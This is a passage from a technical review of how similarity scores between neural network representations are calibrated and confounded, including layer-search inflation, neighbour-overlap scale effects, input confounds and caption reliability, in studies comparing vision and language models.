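The right-hand side equals 1 at t = σ√(2 log M), where log is the natural logarithm. Below that point the inequality says nothing, and above it the probability falls quickly. Integrating over t gives, for two or more pairs,

average of max ≤ μ + σ√(2 log M) + σ/√(2 log M) ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M)

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from 2 to 128 layers per model raises the number of pairs from 4 to 16,384, but the tighter of the two ceilings only doubles, from 2.3σ to 4.6σ above the average. For independent, normally distributed scores, the true expected maximum rises from about 1σ to 4σ above the average.

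How much this matters depends on σ. The general theorem allows σ = 1/2 for any score between 0 and 1, but the resulting ceiling is above 1 and therefore useless. The actual spread is much smaller. Under shuffling, debiased CKA has a spread of 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs, so 4σ is less than 0.006. For neighbour overlap with k = 10, the spread is about 0.001, assuming independent inputs. A search over thousands of layer pairs therefore could not by itself produce the overlap of 0.16 between vision and language models. The risk is greater with small test sets. With 128 inputs, 4σ for debiased CKA is about 0.045.

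### Layers that resemble each other

The ceiling does not require the scores to be independent, and they usually aren't, because neighbouring layers of a network tend to have similar representations. If one layer scores high by luck, the next probably does too, so a hundred layers give far fewer than a hundred separate chances of a high score. In the extreme case, repeating every layer of both models four times would multiply the number of pairs by 16 and leave the maximum unchanged. Correlation weakens the effect but does not remove it, because adding a layer can never lower the maximum and can raise it whenever the new layer differs at all from the old ones.

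*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) shows how often a search across many layers can produce a false alarm, although it used probes rather than similarity scores. The researchers fitted probes to 48 layers of a model that processes proteins. A hundred times, they shuffled the labels within each protein, using the same shuffle at every layer, and refitted the probes. A rule that required only one layer to pass its threshold gave a false alarm in about seven in ten shuffled runs, even though the layers were correlated.

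### A test with artificial models

Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers each. Every layer was an independent table of Gaussian random numbers with eight times as many columns as rows, the highest ratio in their comparisons of real models. The highest CKA between layers of the two models rose with the number of layers, although the models had no shared structure. This is a severe test because the layers were independent, and real layers would offer fewer separate chances of a high score.

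They also tried calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum of the calibrated scores, but the maximum still rose with depth. A 5 percent threshold lets through one unrelated pair in twenty. With two layers per model there are four pairs, and usually none passes. With 128 layers per model, about 820 of the 16,384 pairs pass on average, and the maximum comes from the pair that exceeds the threshold by the most. Rescaling then multiplies the excess by roughly nine, because the chance baseline at this width is about 8/9 and the excess is divided by the remaining 1/9.

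### Calibrating the maximum

The remedy is to apply the same search to the shuffled data:

1. Score every layer of model A against every layer of model B with the inputs correctly paired, and record the maximum, T.
2. Draw one random shuffle of the inputs and apply it to all the layers of model B.
3. Score all the layer pairs again and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
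5. Find the threshold τ and the calibrated score from T and the shuffled maxima, in the same way as for a single layer pair.

Using a single shuffle for all layers in step 2 is essential. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which uses this procedure for all its measures, explains that a common shuffle breaks the correspondence between the models but keeps the one between layers within each model. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the scores of neighbouring layers would no longer rise and fall together. The shuffled search would then have more separate chances of a high score than the real one, and the threshold could come out too high.

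In the artificial models, the calibrated maximum stayed stable at every depth. The procedure also works for other summaries, such as the average of the ten highest scores, as long as the researcher recomputes the same summary after every shuffle. Statisticians have used the version for maxima, known as maxT, since at least 1993. The procedure takes little computation for CKA and neighbour overlap, because each shuffle only reorders Gram matrices or neighbour lists already computed. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap.

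### When the threshold comes from a different layer

The procedure gives a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but Shi and colleagues object to using its calibrated scores to compare small models with large ones.

They start from the fact that the chance baseline of CKA depends on effective dimension, which can vary a great deal between the layers of one network. Suppose one layer pair has a baseline of 0.18 and all the others are at 0.12 or below. With 1,024 inputs, shuffled scores differ from their baselines by only about 0.001, so that pair has the highest score in practically every shuffle. The threshold is therefore just above 0.18, even if the pair that scores highest on correctly paired inputs has a baseline of 0.11.

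Shi and colleagues found this pattern in BLOOMZ, a family of five language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, which they compared with 17 vision models. The threshold was always within 0.003 of the largest baseline. In four of the five language models, that baseline came from the first two layers, while most of the highest observed scores came from the last tenth of the network. The largest effective dimension in those early layers rose from 134 in the smallest model to 242–249 in the three largest. Since the baseline grows with the square root of effective dimension, this increase should raise it by about 35 percent.

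Between the smallest and largest models, the average threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184, and the highest observed CKA rose by about as much, from 0.336 to 0.384. Subtracting the average threshold therefore left 0.20 in both cases and removed the upward trend. But the layer pairs with the highest scores had lower thresholds of their own, between 0.107 and 0.121. When the researchers subtracted those instead, most of the upward trend returned.

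They worked out this explanation after seeing the BLOOMZ results. But for three more families, they predicted the thresholds from the individual models' effective dimensions before computing any score between the new models, and the predictions were accurate.

Their measurements also suggest that the number of layer pairs alone does very little to inflate the maximum CKA in real models. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, the average shuffled maximum exceeded the largest single-pair baseline by only 0.00006. This is compatible with the artificial test, where every layer had the same width and therefore the same baseline, so any of them could produce the maximum by chance. In the real models, one high-dimensional layer usually produces it. Greater depth may still raise the maximum by adding layers with higher effective dimension.

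### How calibration can reverse an order

Calibrating a maximum can change which of two models looks more similar to a vision model, just as calibrating the score of a single layer pair can. With a maximum, though, the threshold and the score may come from different layers. The last two rows of this made-up example use only the threshold of the best-scoring pair.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
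| Highest score over all layer pairs | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Threshold for the maximum | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated score | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Threshold of the best-scoring pair | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Score calibrated with that threshold | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The small model's calibrated score is 0.20/0.90 = 0.22, and the large model's is 0.10/0.70 = 0.14, so calibration reverses their order. The calibrated score falls short of a perfect 1 by (1 − T)/(1 − τ), where T is the raw score and τ is the threshold. This gap is 0.78 for the small model and 0.86 for the large one. With the other numbers unchanged, the order reverses if the large model's threshold exceeds about 0.23. In general, a reversal requires the threshold to increase by more than the raw score from one model to the other.

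Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on where the 0.40 came from. In this example, the best-scoring pair has a threshold of only 0.12, and the large model loses its lead because of a layer that did not contribute to its score. If the best pair had a threshold of 0.30, much of its score could be chance agreement, and the lower calibrated value would be reasonable. Shi and colleagues measured a reversal on the LLaMA family of language models. The best scores and the largest baselines both came from late layers, and calibrating each pair before taking the maximum did not prevent the reversal. On the Pythia family, the raw maximum grew almost four times as fast as the threshold, and the upward trend survived, although the researchers had predicted it would weaken markedly.

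The threshold of the best-scoring pair is a useful check but not a complete solution, because it ignores the search that found the pair. If it is close to the threshold used to calibrate the maximum, the choice between them hardly matters. If the two are far apart, the calibrated maximum depends as much on another layer as on the match.

### Measures with the same baseline at every layer

Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance baseline is the same for every layer of every model. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the threshold for the maximum is close to 0.01 for both small and large models, so calibration lowers scores of 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.29 and 0.39. Calibration can change which of two scores is higher only when the difference between them is about as small as the random variation between shuffles.

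The same reasoning applies to debiased CKA, because its baseline is zero for every layer pair. Shi and colleagues define the size trend as the average rank correlation between score and model size, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the four families they studied, calibration changed this trend by no more than 0.06 for either measure.

Two studies disagree about how calibration affects the correlation between debiased CKA and language-model capability. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration lowered the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on a slightly different set of models and found a change from 0.37 to 0.36. In theory, the change should be small, as in the second result. With 1,024 inputs, the threshold for debiased CKA should stay within about 0.01 of zero, and such a small correction could erase a trend only if the raw scores were very close together.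 The second set of models lacked the largest LLaMA model, but neither paper identifies the cause of the disagreement.

### Fixing the layers in advance

Researchers can avoid searching for the best-matching layers by deciding which layers to compare before computing any scores, such as always the middle layers or always the last ones. The score and its threshold then come from the same pair, so calibration for a single pair is enough. This can change the results substantially. For BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found a trend in calibrated CKA of −0.02 for the maximum score, 0.70 for the middle layers and 0.92 for the last layers.

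However, a fixed rule, such as always comparing middle layers, may miss the best match. When the same researchers took vision features from the last layer instead of the middle one, the median neighbour overlap with language models more than tripled, from 0.043 to 0.144. Changing the layer of the language model altered the overlap by a factor of at most 1.4. The middle of a 24-layer network also may not do the same work as the middle of a 60-layer one.

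Fixing the layers leaves other choices open, such as whether to clip extreme activations. Huh and colleagues clip them before scaling each representation to unit length. With clipping, both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layers rose with BLOOMZ size, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84 after subtracting the chance average. Without clipping, both fell, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92. CKA baselines can also differ across model sizes when the layers are fixed, so calibrating a single pair can still reverse a ranking.

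A compromise is to search for the best layers on one set of inputs and score them on another. A pair of layers that scored highest by chance on the first set has no advantage on the second if the inputs are independent. Koepke and colleagues did something similar when they selected layers on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions and used the same layers on much larger test sets. Computing debiased CKA or neighbour overlap on the second set would avoid both the inflation from the search and a threshold set by an unrelated layer.

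## How many neighbours among how many inputs

Neighbour overlap has the same chance baseline at every width and layer, but the meaning of a score depends on k, the number of neighbours counted for each input, and n, the number of inputs searched, both of which the researcher chooses. Huh and colleagues counted ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, or about 1 percent of the data. Ten neighbours among 15 million are less than a ten-thousandth of 1 percent. Researchers can call both "local" agreement at k = 10, but a high score in the small set means that two models put an input in the same general region, while a high score in the large set means that they agree on its closest matches out of millions.

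### Agreement for want of anything closer

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cars. Suppose the query is a side view of a car, with a caption that names the car's model. If the collection contains only one other car, its photograph is the nearest neighbour in the vision model and its caption is the nearest neighbour in the language model, because nothing else looks like a car or mentions one. The overlap at k = 1 is perfect for this query, but any two models that can tell cars from other things would have produced it.

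After several thousand cars are added, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a different car model photographed from the same side. The language model's nearest neighbour may be a caption that names the same car model, whatever the angle of the photograph. Both neighbours are better matches than the old one, but they are different items, so the overlap for this query drops to zero.

Real collections get denser in this way as they grow. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images to a million, the average cosine similarity between the original images and their nearest neighbours in a vision model rose from 0.799 to 0.906. For the captions in a language model, it rose from 0.502 to 0.757. The ten nearest captions in the large collection were closer, at 0.701, than the single nearest caption in the small one.

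### From 1,024 inputs to 15 million

The main experiment kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries and enlarged only the pool searched for neighbours. The larger pools held one million English Wikipedia pairs and 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The vision model was DINOv2-base, trained on images without captions, and the language model was OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters.

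Duplicates would have spoiled the test, since two copies of the same picture with the same caption are each other's nearest neighbours in almost any model. The researchers reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as "Coat of arms", which occurred 2,716 times in the Wikipedia data. These steps cut the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million pairs to 2.4 million and the LAION pool from 20 million to 17.3 million. The researchers drew the final sets at random from what remained.

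At k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. The two models went from sharing an average of 1.35 of each query's ten neighbours to sharing about one neighbour for every twelve queries. At k = 1, the overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Even the overlap that remained may overstate the models' similarity, because most of the matches in the large pools were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

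An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level of ten in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues answer that two models with the same representation would agree on neighbours at every scale, so beating chance isn't the issue. That seems right as a test of full convergence, but it is less useful for judging partial agreement. An overlap this far above chance does show that the models share some fine structure, unless the leftover duplicates account for it.

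When the researchers set k to n/100, so that it grew with the pool, the overlap stayed stable instead of falling. Each query then had 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, 10,000 among a million and 150,000 among 15 million.

They also checked several other explanations for the fall at fixed k:

- Choosing the best layers afresh at each pool size, with a correction for the search, left the pattern unchanged.
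- So did replacing either model with a larger one or with a model from another family.
- Machine-written captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop them falling.
- Video–text and audio–text pairs showed the same pattern in pools of up to 100,000 items.

The increase from one million to 15 million inputs also changes the source from Wikipedia to the wider web, so the last part of the drop may partly reflect a change in the kind of data.

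### Models of the same kind of data

A measure that becomes stricter as the pool grows might give lower scores for any two models. To test this, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the Wikipedia pool for pairs of models that process the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 percent of queries at every pool size, and two sizes of DINOv2 did for 35 to 45 percent. The main text also gives the combined range, 35 to 62 percent, for 15 million inputs, but the plots of these pairs stop at one million. Same-modality overlap at k = 1 fell by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of about fifty for the vision–language pair.

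Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison because they share a training recipe and most of their training data. The researchers therefore also compared DINOv2 with CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions. This pair agreed less than the pairs from one family, but its overlap was much more stable than the overlap between vision and language models.

### What happens to the trend with model strength

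Koepke and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with a range of language models. On the original 1,024 inputs with k = 10, the stronger language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2, as Huh and colleagues had found. With a million inputs and the same k, the differences between weak and strong language models shrank and the trend disappeared. Raising k to n/100 restored the trend, which then largely matched the original.

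They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure, roughly which broad category a thing belongs to, and that better language models share more of it. In their view, none of the original evidence concerns fine structure, because ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs is a coarse measure. They apply the same point to the claim by Gröger and colleagues that local neighbourhoods are what models share, which rests on neighbourhoods of about the same relative size.

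Gröger and colleagues varied k on the 1,024 inputs. The agreement stayed above chance at every value they tried, and the trend with model strength was clearest at small k and flattened at large k. They infer that the gains from scale are concentrated in the smallest neighbourhoods. This can be consistent with the apparently opposite result from a million inputs, because the neighbourhoods in the two studies hardly overlap in size as a share of the data. A single neighbour among 1,024 inputs is already 0.1 percent of the data, while ten neighbours among a million are 0.001 percent. Both studies would be correct if the trend were strong at 1 percent, weaker at 10 percent and absent at 0.001 percent.

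### The crossing argument

Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. They argue that the fall comes at least partly from a change in what is measured, because using the same k with a larger pool of inputs means comparing the models over shorter distances.

For a given query, a boundary separates its k nearest inputs in model A from all the others. Distances are somewhat different in model B, so some inputs cross the boundary, which lowers the overlap between the two sets of neighbours. An input close to the boundary can cross after a small change in distance, but one far from it is unlikely to cross.

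A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Model A places the other inputs at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on from the query. Model B's distances are the same plus a random amount between 0 and 2, drawn separately for each input. With k = 10, the only possible change to the set of neighbours is that the eleventh input replaces the tenth. This happens one time in eight, so the average overlap is 0.99. If the same space holds a hundred times as many inputs, at distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, the ten nearest all lie within 0.1 of the query. The random amounts are as large as before, so they mix these ten with dozens of others, and the overlap at k = 10 drops to about 0.3. Raising k to 1,000 moves the boundary back out to a distance of 10. Roughly 25 of the 1,000 neighbours then change, and the overlap is about 0.975.

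The two models were the same for all three scores. They disagreed in each case, but the disagreement was small compared with the distances in the first and third cases and large compared with those in the second.

Shi and colleagues prove a general version. For any cut-off distance in model B, the number of neighbours replaced is always between X, the number of A's neighbours that lie beyond the cut-off in B, and Y, the number of A's non-neighbours that lie within it. If the cut-off gives X and Y the same average, κ, then the expected number replaced differs from κ by at most √(κ/2). The lost overlap is therefore about κ/k. In the crowded version of the example, κ is about 7, so about seven of the ten neighbours change.

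The theorem requires independently drawn test inputs and a mild continuity condition, but it assumes nothing about the form of the disagreement. It also holds if one model stretches all the distances from a query without changing their order, because this moves no input across the boundary.

Predicting the fall requires knowing how much two real models disagree at short distances, which the theorem does not specify. Shi and colleagues tried to estimate this disagreement from smaller sets. None of their estimators passed a preliminary check on artificial data, so they never ran the planned test of the predictions. In an informal comparison, the predicted fall was too slow for every vision–language pair. For now, the argument therefore supports only an "at least partly" explanation of the fall, and nobody has estimated how large that part is.

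They also conjecture how the overlap changes as n grows without limit and k stays fixed. It should rise to 1 if the two models match up to a local change of scale. It should settle between 0 and 1 if both are smooth but stretch the space differently in different directions. It should fall to 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. They describe the collapse in overlap between vision and language as consistent with the last case, in which the models really do differ in fine structure.

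### Testing the two readings

If the stricter test were the only cause of the fall in overlap, pairs of vision models would show it as strongly as vision–language pairs, and if the test had no effect, pairs of models that agree reasonably well would show no fall. Measurements by Shi and colleagues bear on both possibilities. They used features from the models' middle layers and nested sets of n = 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, so the kind of data stayed the same as n grew. The slope in the table is the change in log overlap per unit change in log n, at k = 10. The last column converts the slope into the share of the overlap that remains when n grows 64-fold.

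| Models compared | Number of pairs | Median slope | Share left after 64-fold enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different random seeds | 4 | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision model and language model | 15 | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | – | −1.00 | 1.6% |

The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Using features from the last layer of the vision models raised the scores considerably but left a slope of −0.42.

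Two vision models lost more than half of their overlap, so the raw score can drop sharply even between models that take the same pictures as input. This supports the scale argument. But the models that differed only in their seeds lost almost nothing under the same change of scale, and vision–language pairs lost far more than vision pairs. Relative to the agreement among vision models, the agreement between vision and language shrank by a factor of about 4.5, so the finer test reveals a disagreement that already existed.

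The two positions are closer than they appear. Shi and colleagues are right that 0.135 and 0.008 measure different things, so the second number doesn't refute the first. Koepke and colleagues are also right that vision and language models agree much less on close neighbours than on broad regions, and that the original experiment could not have detected this. The same-modality comparison doesn't show whether the poor agreement on fine detail comes from gaps in the captions or from the models arranging shared information differently.

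### A curve instead of one number

Two pairs of models can have the same overlap at k/n = 1 percent even if only one pair keeps that overlap down to 0.01 percent. A curve of overlap against k/n would show this difference, which a single score would miss. The same curve for two good models of one modality would show how much decline to expect from the finer scale. Shi and colleagues also suggest reporting trends with model size at several values of k/n, which would show whether larger models agree more on close neighbours or only on broad regions. It would also show where, between 1 percent and 0.001 percent, the trend in language-model strength fades out.

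A curve of overlap against k reaches 1 for every pair of models when k covers all n − 1 other inputs, so the chance level, k/(n − 1), should be subtracted or drawn beside it. In the COCO test, the median vision–language overlap with 100 neighbours among 256 inputs was only 1.10 times chance.

Fixing k/n makes scores from sets of different sizes comparable, though not perfectly. On COCO, median scores at the same k/n differed from those for k = 10 by at most 4 percent for k = 100, but by up to 19 percent for k = 1. A later test replaced the language models with sentence encoders. At k = 10 and k = 100, the scores for all pairs taken together met a stability criterion fixed before any scores were computed. Researchers should still report n, particularly for very small k.

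The fraction of shared neighbours also depends on the composition of the dataset, so a value from one dataset doesn't apply to another. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision models on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. The fraction ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 with one image per class, and from 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty. In the second case, a query has enough images of its own class to fill all ten neighbour places, and the models easily agree on the class.

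An alternative is to fix a distance instead of a count. In the variable-k version that Koepke and colleagues propose, each query's radius in each model is its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among a fixed set of queries. As the pool grows, every item inside the radius counts as a neighbour, and the score is the number of items in both models' neighbourhoods divided by the number in either. On ImageNet, this score stayed stable as the pool grew from 1 to 49 images per class, while the overlap at fixed k declined. This version removes the dependence on pool size, but it measures agreement only at the scale set by the original queries, so a researcher has to shrink the radius to learn whether two models agree on anything finer.

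## What the test inputs add and hide

Two test sets of the same size can give different similarity scores because the scores depend partly on the structure of the inputs. Photographs with nearly identical pixels are close together in almost any vision model's representation, which raises the scores. Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, which lowers the scores. Adding more inputs of the same kind does not reduce either effect, and shuffling the pairing does not correct for them.

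### Similarity already present in the pixels

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared two pairs of ResNet-18 networks. The first pair was two scrambled copies of a network trained on ImageNet photographs, each made by adding different random noise to every weight. The second pair was the intact network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The second pair should be much more alike than the first. But on 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the intact network and its copy had a CKA of 0.95.

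Some of this similarity may be due to chance, since 20 images are very few for ordinary CKA. Cui and colleagues attribute the similarity to the images. Even a scrambled first layer gives similar outputs for images with similar pixels, so both Gram matrices resemble the Gram matrix of the raw images, and therefore each other.

A made-up case shows how much this can hide. Let P be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, and let R and S be what each of two networks adds to it. With everything centred and scaled to norm 1, suppose the networks' Gram matrices are

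K = √0.9 · P + √0.1 · R and L = √0.9 · P + √0.1 · S

The CKA of K and L is 0.9 if P, R and S are unrelated, and 1 if R and S are identical. Similarity in what the networks do beyond copying the input structure can therefore raise the score only from 0.9 to 1.

Calibration by shuffling doesn't help here. A shuffle moves the rows and columns of L, including its copy of P, so the two copies of P no longer line up and the score drops to the chance baseline. If the resulting threshold is 0.05, the calibrated score is 0.85/0.95, or 0.89. The shuffled scores show what to expect from two unrelated networks, but these networks are related through their inputs. A test for similarity beyond what the inputs produce has to keep the input structure in place, for example by swapping only inputs that are already alike as raw data.

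Whether the shared input structure counts as bias depends on what the similarity score is used to show. Two networks that both preserve pixel similarity do have similar representations. A high score is misleading only as evidence that training made them similar, because they would have been similar without any training.

Because a vision model receives pixels and a language model receives words, the inputs can inflate their similarity score only if images with similar pixels also tend to have captions with similar words. This is true of maps and coats of arms on Wikipedia.

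### Regressing out the inputs

Cui and colleagues remove the input similarity from each network before comparing them. Their deconfounded CKA, which is unrelated to debiased CKA despite the similar name, takes four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs.
2. For each network, find the multiple of K₀ that best fits its Gram matrix K. The coefficient is α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ‖K₀‖².
3. Subtract αK₀ from K. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the result and rescale it, so that it is again a valid Gram matrix.
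4. Compute CKA from the two adjusted matrices.

The same subtraction works for RSA, using tables of distances instead of Gram matrices and without the eigenvalue step. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation still doesn't change either measure.

In the ResNet example, the correction lowered the scrambled pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the related pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the related pair now scores higher, as expected. In the made-up case, subtracting P would leave only R and S, which would score about zero if they were unrelated. The remaining 0.43 means the scrambled networks still share something, perhaps chance agreement or input structure that a single multiple of K₀ doesn't capture.

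In a larger test, Cui and colleagues made 50 scrambled networks as controls, either by adding noise or by permuting the weights within each layer, and scored every pair on the CIFAR-10 test images. They then trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch and compared each one with the ImageNet network. A trained pair passed if its score was above the 95 percent range of the scrambled pairs. In the fourth of the network's eight blocks, no trained pair passed with ordinary CKA against the noisy controls, and 28 percent passed against the permuted ones. With deconfounded CKA, every trained pair passed against both. From the fifth block on, almost no pair passed with either measure.

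Scrambled networks are a useful control even without the regression, because they show what score the architecture and images produce without learned structure in the weights. Networks with fresh random weights would be a slightly different control, because the behavior of scrambled networks depends on the scale of the added noise.

The correction also improved a comparison across languages. The researchers adapted one language model to English, Spanish, Polish and Russian data and tested whether the model changed more when the new data were less like English. The correction raised the rank correlation between language similarity and representation similarity from −0.36 to 0.92, though this result rests on very few distinct cases because there were only four languages. In another test, on whether similar networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images, it raised the correlation only from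 0.139 to 0.145.

Regressing out input similarity can remove part of a real agreement between two networks. This happens, for example, if both have learned to recognise night scenes and those scenes are also alike as raw pixels. The regression can also leave some of the input's effect in place, because it assumes that input similarity adds to the other sources of similarity. Cui and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails in deep layers, where their correction helped least. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the input improved detection there, but it also discards whatever the earlier layers had learned.

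### Different features with the same geometry

Inputs can also make two networks look alike even if they respond to entirely different features. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe one system that represents only how shiny objects are and another that represents only their shape. If shiny objects in the test set also tend to have similar shapes, like balloons and light bulbs, the two systems produce similar tables of distances and a high RSA score. The paper calls this a mimic effect. With different objects, the same two systems may score low, which the paper calls a modulation effect.

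They produced both effects in image classifiers. One network learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and others learned from copies with a single coloured pixel whose position indicated the category. These other networks classified perfectly when the pixel was present but performed close to chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing useful about the pictures themselves.

In one version, the researchers placed the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On test images that contained the pixel, RSA between the two networks was then almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not match. Regressing out pixel similarity would probably not remove the match, because one pixel out of 1,024 barely changes the raw similarity of two images. Dujmović and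 colleagues warn that regression may not be enough in general, because researchers can subtract only the confounds they know about.

A repeat of the experiment used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied entirely on a small patch in the image matched the distances in the monkey data as well as networks trained on natural photographs did, provided the patch positions followed those distances.

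Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs can contain a similar confound, even without patches arranged to match a monkey's brain, because their categories come in hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. A network that uses only texture and one that uses only shape will therefore both place dogs near cats and far from ships. In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they argue that existing image sets probably contain such confounds, and recommend altering the images to remove them.

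The reply is most convincing when the agreement is coarse. Many features would separate animals from vehicles, so agreement on that division is weak evidence of which features two models use. Agreement on a ranking of fifty dog breeds is stronger evidence, because far fewer features would produce the same ranking.

### Equivalent networks that look different

The opposite error can occur when the inputs have a symmetry. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons that respond to a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

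Suppose the test stimuli are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the neurons' preferred directions match these angles, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the inner product of any two different representations is zero. If the preferred directions are all turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons, and neighbouring stimuli have an inner product of one half. A linear readout recovers the direction exactly in both cases, but the CKA between the two versions is 0.82. Every possible shuffle of the four stimuli gives the same score, so calibrating against shuffles would show no relationship between the two versions.

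The same thing happened when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained a thousand small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among those with 15 active neurons, CKA fell steadily as the offset between two networks' preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset had no clear effect on how well the networks reproduced the images. Regressing out the input similarity can't in general remove the offset's effect on CKA.

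The variation is probably small in most wide layers, because it shrinks roughly with the square of the number of neurons when each neuron has a fixed range of response. It persists if each neuron responds only to a narrow range, or if training leaves only a few neurons active. The offset itself also matters for any task that treats some directions as special, such as telling upright characters from sideways ones.

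### One caption per scene

The input problem that most directly affects image-to-text comparisons is that a caption describes only part of a scene. One person might caption a photograph "a man throwing a frisbee", and another might caption it "a sunny afternoon in the park". A language model represents the two captions differently, but a vision model cannot match that difference because it receives the same photograph both times.

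Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this as measurement error. The representation of one caption is the average over all the captions people might write for the scene, plus a deviation specific to that caption. Let B be the covariance of the scene averages across scenes, and W the average covariance of the deviations. A single caption then has covariance B + W. The covariance between the image and text representations contains no W, provided the deviations are unrelated to the images once the scene is fixed. The deviations therefore enlarge the denominator of CKA and leave the numerator alone:

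observed CKA = CKA of the scene averages × A(image) × A(text), with A = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W‖

A is the reliability factor, between 0 and 1. With a single neuron, a scene variance of 3 and a caption variance of 2 give a reliability of 3/5. Averaging the representations of r captions of the same scene divides W by r, so the reliability approaches 1 as r grows.

Differences in reliability can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose language model A has a true alignment of 0.5 with a vision model and a reliability of 0.6, while language model B has a true alignment of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.9. If the image side is perfectly reliable, the observed scores are 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B. The table shows what happens as more captions are averaged, assuming the deviations lie in the same directions as the differences between scenes.

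| Captions averaged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.379 |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0.441 | 0.391 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.400 |

These values use the Spearman–Brown formula, A(r) = rA / (1 + (r − 1)A), which psychologists have long used to calculate how much more reliable a longer test would be. Kutlu proves that the formula understates the gain unless the deviations have the same directions and proportions as the scene differences. If the deviations lay in entirely separate directions, for instance because captions of one scene differed only in sentence structure, five captions would raise reliability from 0.6 to 0.97, compared with 0.88 under the formula.

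Estimating B and W separately requires at least two captions per scene. Two captions of one scene share the scene average but not the deviations, so the covariance between them is B. The covariance of a single caption with itself is B + W. Kutlu uses the same unbiased estimator as debiased CKA throughout, so model width does not inflate the results.

### Predicting the effect of more captions

Kutlu compared the vision model DINOv2-giant with 16 language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The tests used 3,200 COCO photographs with five human captions each and 5,000 MSR-VTT video clips with 20 captions each. The vision model received four different sets of frames from each clip, so Kutlu could estimate reliability for the vision model as well as the language models. Kutlu fixed the hypotheses and tolerances before the main analysis but did not register them publicly.

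The main test used two captions per clip to predict the CKA that the average of 6, 12 or 18 other captions would give. The mean error on MSR-VTT was at most 0.004, well within the tolerance of 0.03. Spearman–Brown predictions were about 0.01 too low, as the theorem implies. On COCO, the mean errors were 0.009 to 0.014, but their intervals extended up to 0.035, so the test failed. The COCO version made its predictions on one half of the photographs and checked them on the other, which added sampling error.

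The success on video mainly shows that two captions are enough to estimate the terms of the averaging formula, because the formula holds exactly if the captions of a scene are interchangeable. The test can't show that averaging over more and more captions approaches alignment with the scene itself. If nobody mentions the colour of the sky, the average will omit it too, however many captions are added.

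### Rankings after correction

Reliability ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 across language models on COCO, and from 0.20 to 0.58 on MSR-VTT. The reliability of a single set of video frames ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across vision models, so most of the loss came from the text. The corrected scores for MSR-VTT also account for the reliability of the video frames. The table shows five of the 16 models.

| Language model | COCO: raw | Reliability | Corrected | MSR-VTT: raw | Reliability | Corrected |
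|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.399 | 0.548 |
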